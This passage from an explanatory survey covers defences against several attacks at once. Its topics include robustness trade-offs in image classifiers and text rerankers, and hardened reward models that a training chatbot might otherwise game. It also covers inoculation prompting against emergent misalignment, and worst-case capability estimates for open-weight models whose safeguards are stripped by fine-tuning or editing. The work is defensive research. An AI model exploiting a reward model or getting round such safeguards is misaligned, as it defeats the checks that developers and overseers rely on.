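maxᵢ *L*(*A*ᵢ(*x*)).

When a defence's results are averaged across attacks, good results on an easy attack can make up for failure on a hard one. A worst-case score counts only the most damaging attack on each picture, which matches an attacker who is free to choose the attack.

They tried this on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour images, with attacks that limit either the largest change to any value (L∞) or the total change (L1). A network trained only on L∞ attacks classified 71.0% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose either kind. A network trained only on L1 attacks scored 66.2% under L1 attacks and 53.1% when the attacker could choose. Training on the average of the two attacks raised accuracy against either kind to 59.4%, and training on the worst case raised it to 61.1%. If covering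 both attacks involved no trade-off, one network could have reached 66.2%. In most of their experiments, covering several attacks added 5–10 percentage points of error compared with a specialist network.

They also proved that such a trade-off is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, each input has one strong feature and many weak ones, and either the strong feature alone or the weak ones together are enough to identify the category. An L∞ attack changes every feature slightly, which overturns the weak ones but not the strong one. An L1 attack can concentrate all of its allowed change on the strong feature. A classifier has to rely on either the strong feature or the weak ones, and no classifier does better than guessing when averaged over the two attacks. Real data is far messier, so the proof shows that defences can conflict, but not how often they do.

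A defence that covers each attack separately may still fail against a mixture. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using whichever of pixel noise or a small rotation was worse for each image. The network was right 83.8% of the time when the attacker chose one of the two, but only 62.6% of the time when the attacker blended weaker versions of both. Blending L∞ and L1 noise on CIFAR10 made much less difference, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. The problem has also appeared in at least one language model defence, the combination of filtering and circuit breakers in *Deep Ignorance*, which withstood either fine-tuning or a passage in the prompt but failed when one followed the other.

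Cost is a further obstacle, because the work grows in proportion to the number of attacks, and simulating fine-tuning is slow even by itself.

### Search engines and reward models

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, built a fuller grid for models that score texts. They studied retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which order those passages; and reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during its training. These models suit the question because it is easy to define when an attack succeeds, which is when a bad text outscores a good one or irrelevant text raises a score.

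The table gives their results for rerankers. In the first three columns, the attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, and the figure is the average number of steps this takes, so higher is better. In the last column, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage, and the figure is how often this raises the score, so lower is better.

| Trained against | Typing errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps chosen by a language model | Inserted sentences |
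|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Typing errors | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| All four together | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

Defences against one kind of edit also protected against other kinds, but protection hardly transferred between edits and inserted text. Training against inserted text made the reranker slightly easier to beat by editing. For reward models, though, the same training raised the number of steps needed to attack with typing errors from 98 to 163.

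The combined training came close to the best specialist on every attack it included, and the reranker's ordinary performance rose slightly, from 61.5 to 62.4. This is better than the image classifiers' result and suggests that covering several attacks need not always involve a trade-off. The third column is evidence about untested attacks, because none of the training methods used swaps chosen by a language model. Combined training slowed that attack from 88 steps to 116, but it still succeeded 92.4% of the time, compared with 93.8% before, even though it closely resembles attacks the training did cover. Training against typing errors alone did about as well.

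There is some sign that hardening a reward model has a wider benefit. A chatbot in training effectively attacks its reward model, because it learns to give whatever answers score highly, including those scored highly by mistake. Tamber and colleagues trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with a strongly hardened one. In one comparison, a judge model preferred the answers from the chatbot trained with the hardened model 46.5% of the time and those from the other chatbot 42.5% of the time. The rest were ties.

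### Combining defences from different stages

Defences from different stages of a model's development can also be combined. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested one such pair on three models with 6.9 billion weights, two of which had alignment pretraining. After fine-tuning without inoculation, 6.6–7.3% of the models' answers showed emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning with a strong inoculation prompt reduced the rate to 0.2–0.3%. The benefit of inoculation was the same with and without alignment pretraining, to within 3 percentage points.

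The two defences combine without measurable interference, but this doesn't show that their effects add up. All three models started from nearly the same rate, so alignment pretraining had done little or nothing against this attack, and inoculation accounts for the improvement. The test's 3-point margin is also almost half of the whole effect. This hardly matters with the strong prompt, since every model ended near zero, but a weaker prompt could lose a good part of its benefit and still pass the test.

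The pair is still useful because alignment pretraining improves the model's default behaviour. Some of inoculation's protection remained when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt at test time. The leftover trigger that *Conditional misalignment* describes could still be a problem, and Gautam and colleagues tried to fix this by adding consistency training.

Other pairs may work less well together. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) ran about 700 combinations of defences for machine learning in general, including defences against altered inputs and poisoned data as well as methods for privacy and watermarking. Whether one defence weakened another depended on the stage at which each acted and, within a stage, on their order. A developer can't infer how strong a combination is from tests of each defence alone, and has to retest the earlier defences whenever a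 new one is added.

### What a developer can claim after testing

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts by one route and none succeeds. The usual statistical rule (3 divided by the number of attempts) puts the true success rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind against the same model, not to a cleverer attack by the same route or to an attack by a different route. Nasr and colleagues make the general point that the most an evaluation can show in a defence's favour is that the evaluation failed to break it.

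Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply this to the release of open weights in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They treat prompt tests as giving only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and ask developers to cover fine-tuning, steering, editing, pruning, quantization, distillation, merging and backdoors as well. They acknowledge that current safeguards typically fail against at least one of these.

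A developer can avoid much of the problem by assuming that every safeguard will fail and measuring what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level for biology. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI describes this as testing a "reasonable range" of the changes a malicious party could make.

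That claim doesn't depend on protection carrying over from one route to another. The researchers also let the model browse the web during its biology training, so the estimate partly allows for facts that the model lacks but can look up. But the estimate depends on the skill of the attackers who produced it, and later tools or better training methods could make the model more capable than estimated after its weights are released. This kind of estimate also works much better for dangerous abilities than for bad tendencies. A few thousand examples can make many models broadly malicious, so nearly all of them would fail a worst-case test of malice, and the results would be little help in deciding which to release.

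Few developers seem to have done even this much. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month before gpt-oss, found no evidence in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed.

### The weakest route within reach

In the notation used earlier, *S*(*D*, *r*) is the success rate of route *r* against defence *D*. An attacker who can use any route in a set *R*, and who finds the best one, succeeds at the rate

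max over *r* in *R* of *S*(*D*, *r*).

By this measure, Kuo and colleagues' combination of TAR and abliteration-resistant tuning was a modest improvement. The better of their two attacks succeeded 67% of the time against it, compared with 77% against the best single defence. The true figure could be higher, because the maximum covers only routes that have been tested, each on its own, and a mixture of routes may succeed more often than any single route.

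The set *R* depends on the attacker's access, so the same test results can support a strong claim for a chat service but only a weak one for an open-weights release.

Editing and fine-tuning matter as attack routes even if most people who download a model lack the skill to use them. Tse and colleagues explain that one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model, which anyone can then run with ordinary prompts. For an open release, the developer therefore has to work out *R* from what the most skilled likely attacker can do.
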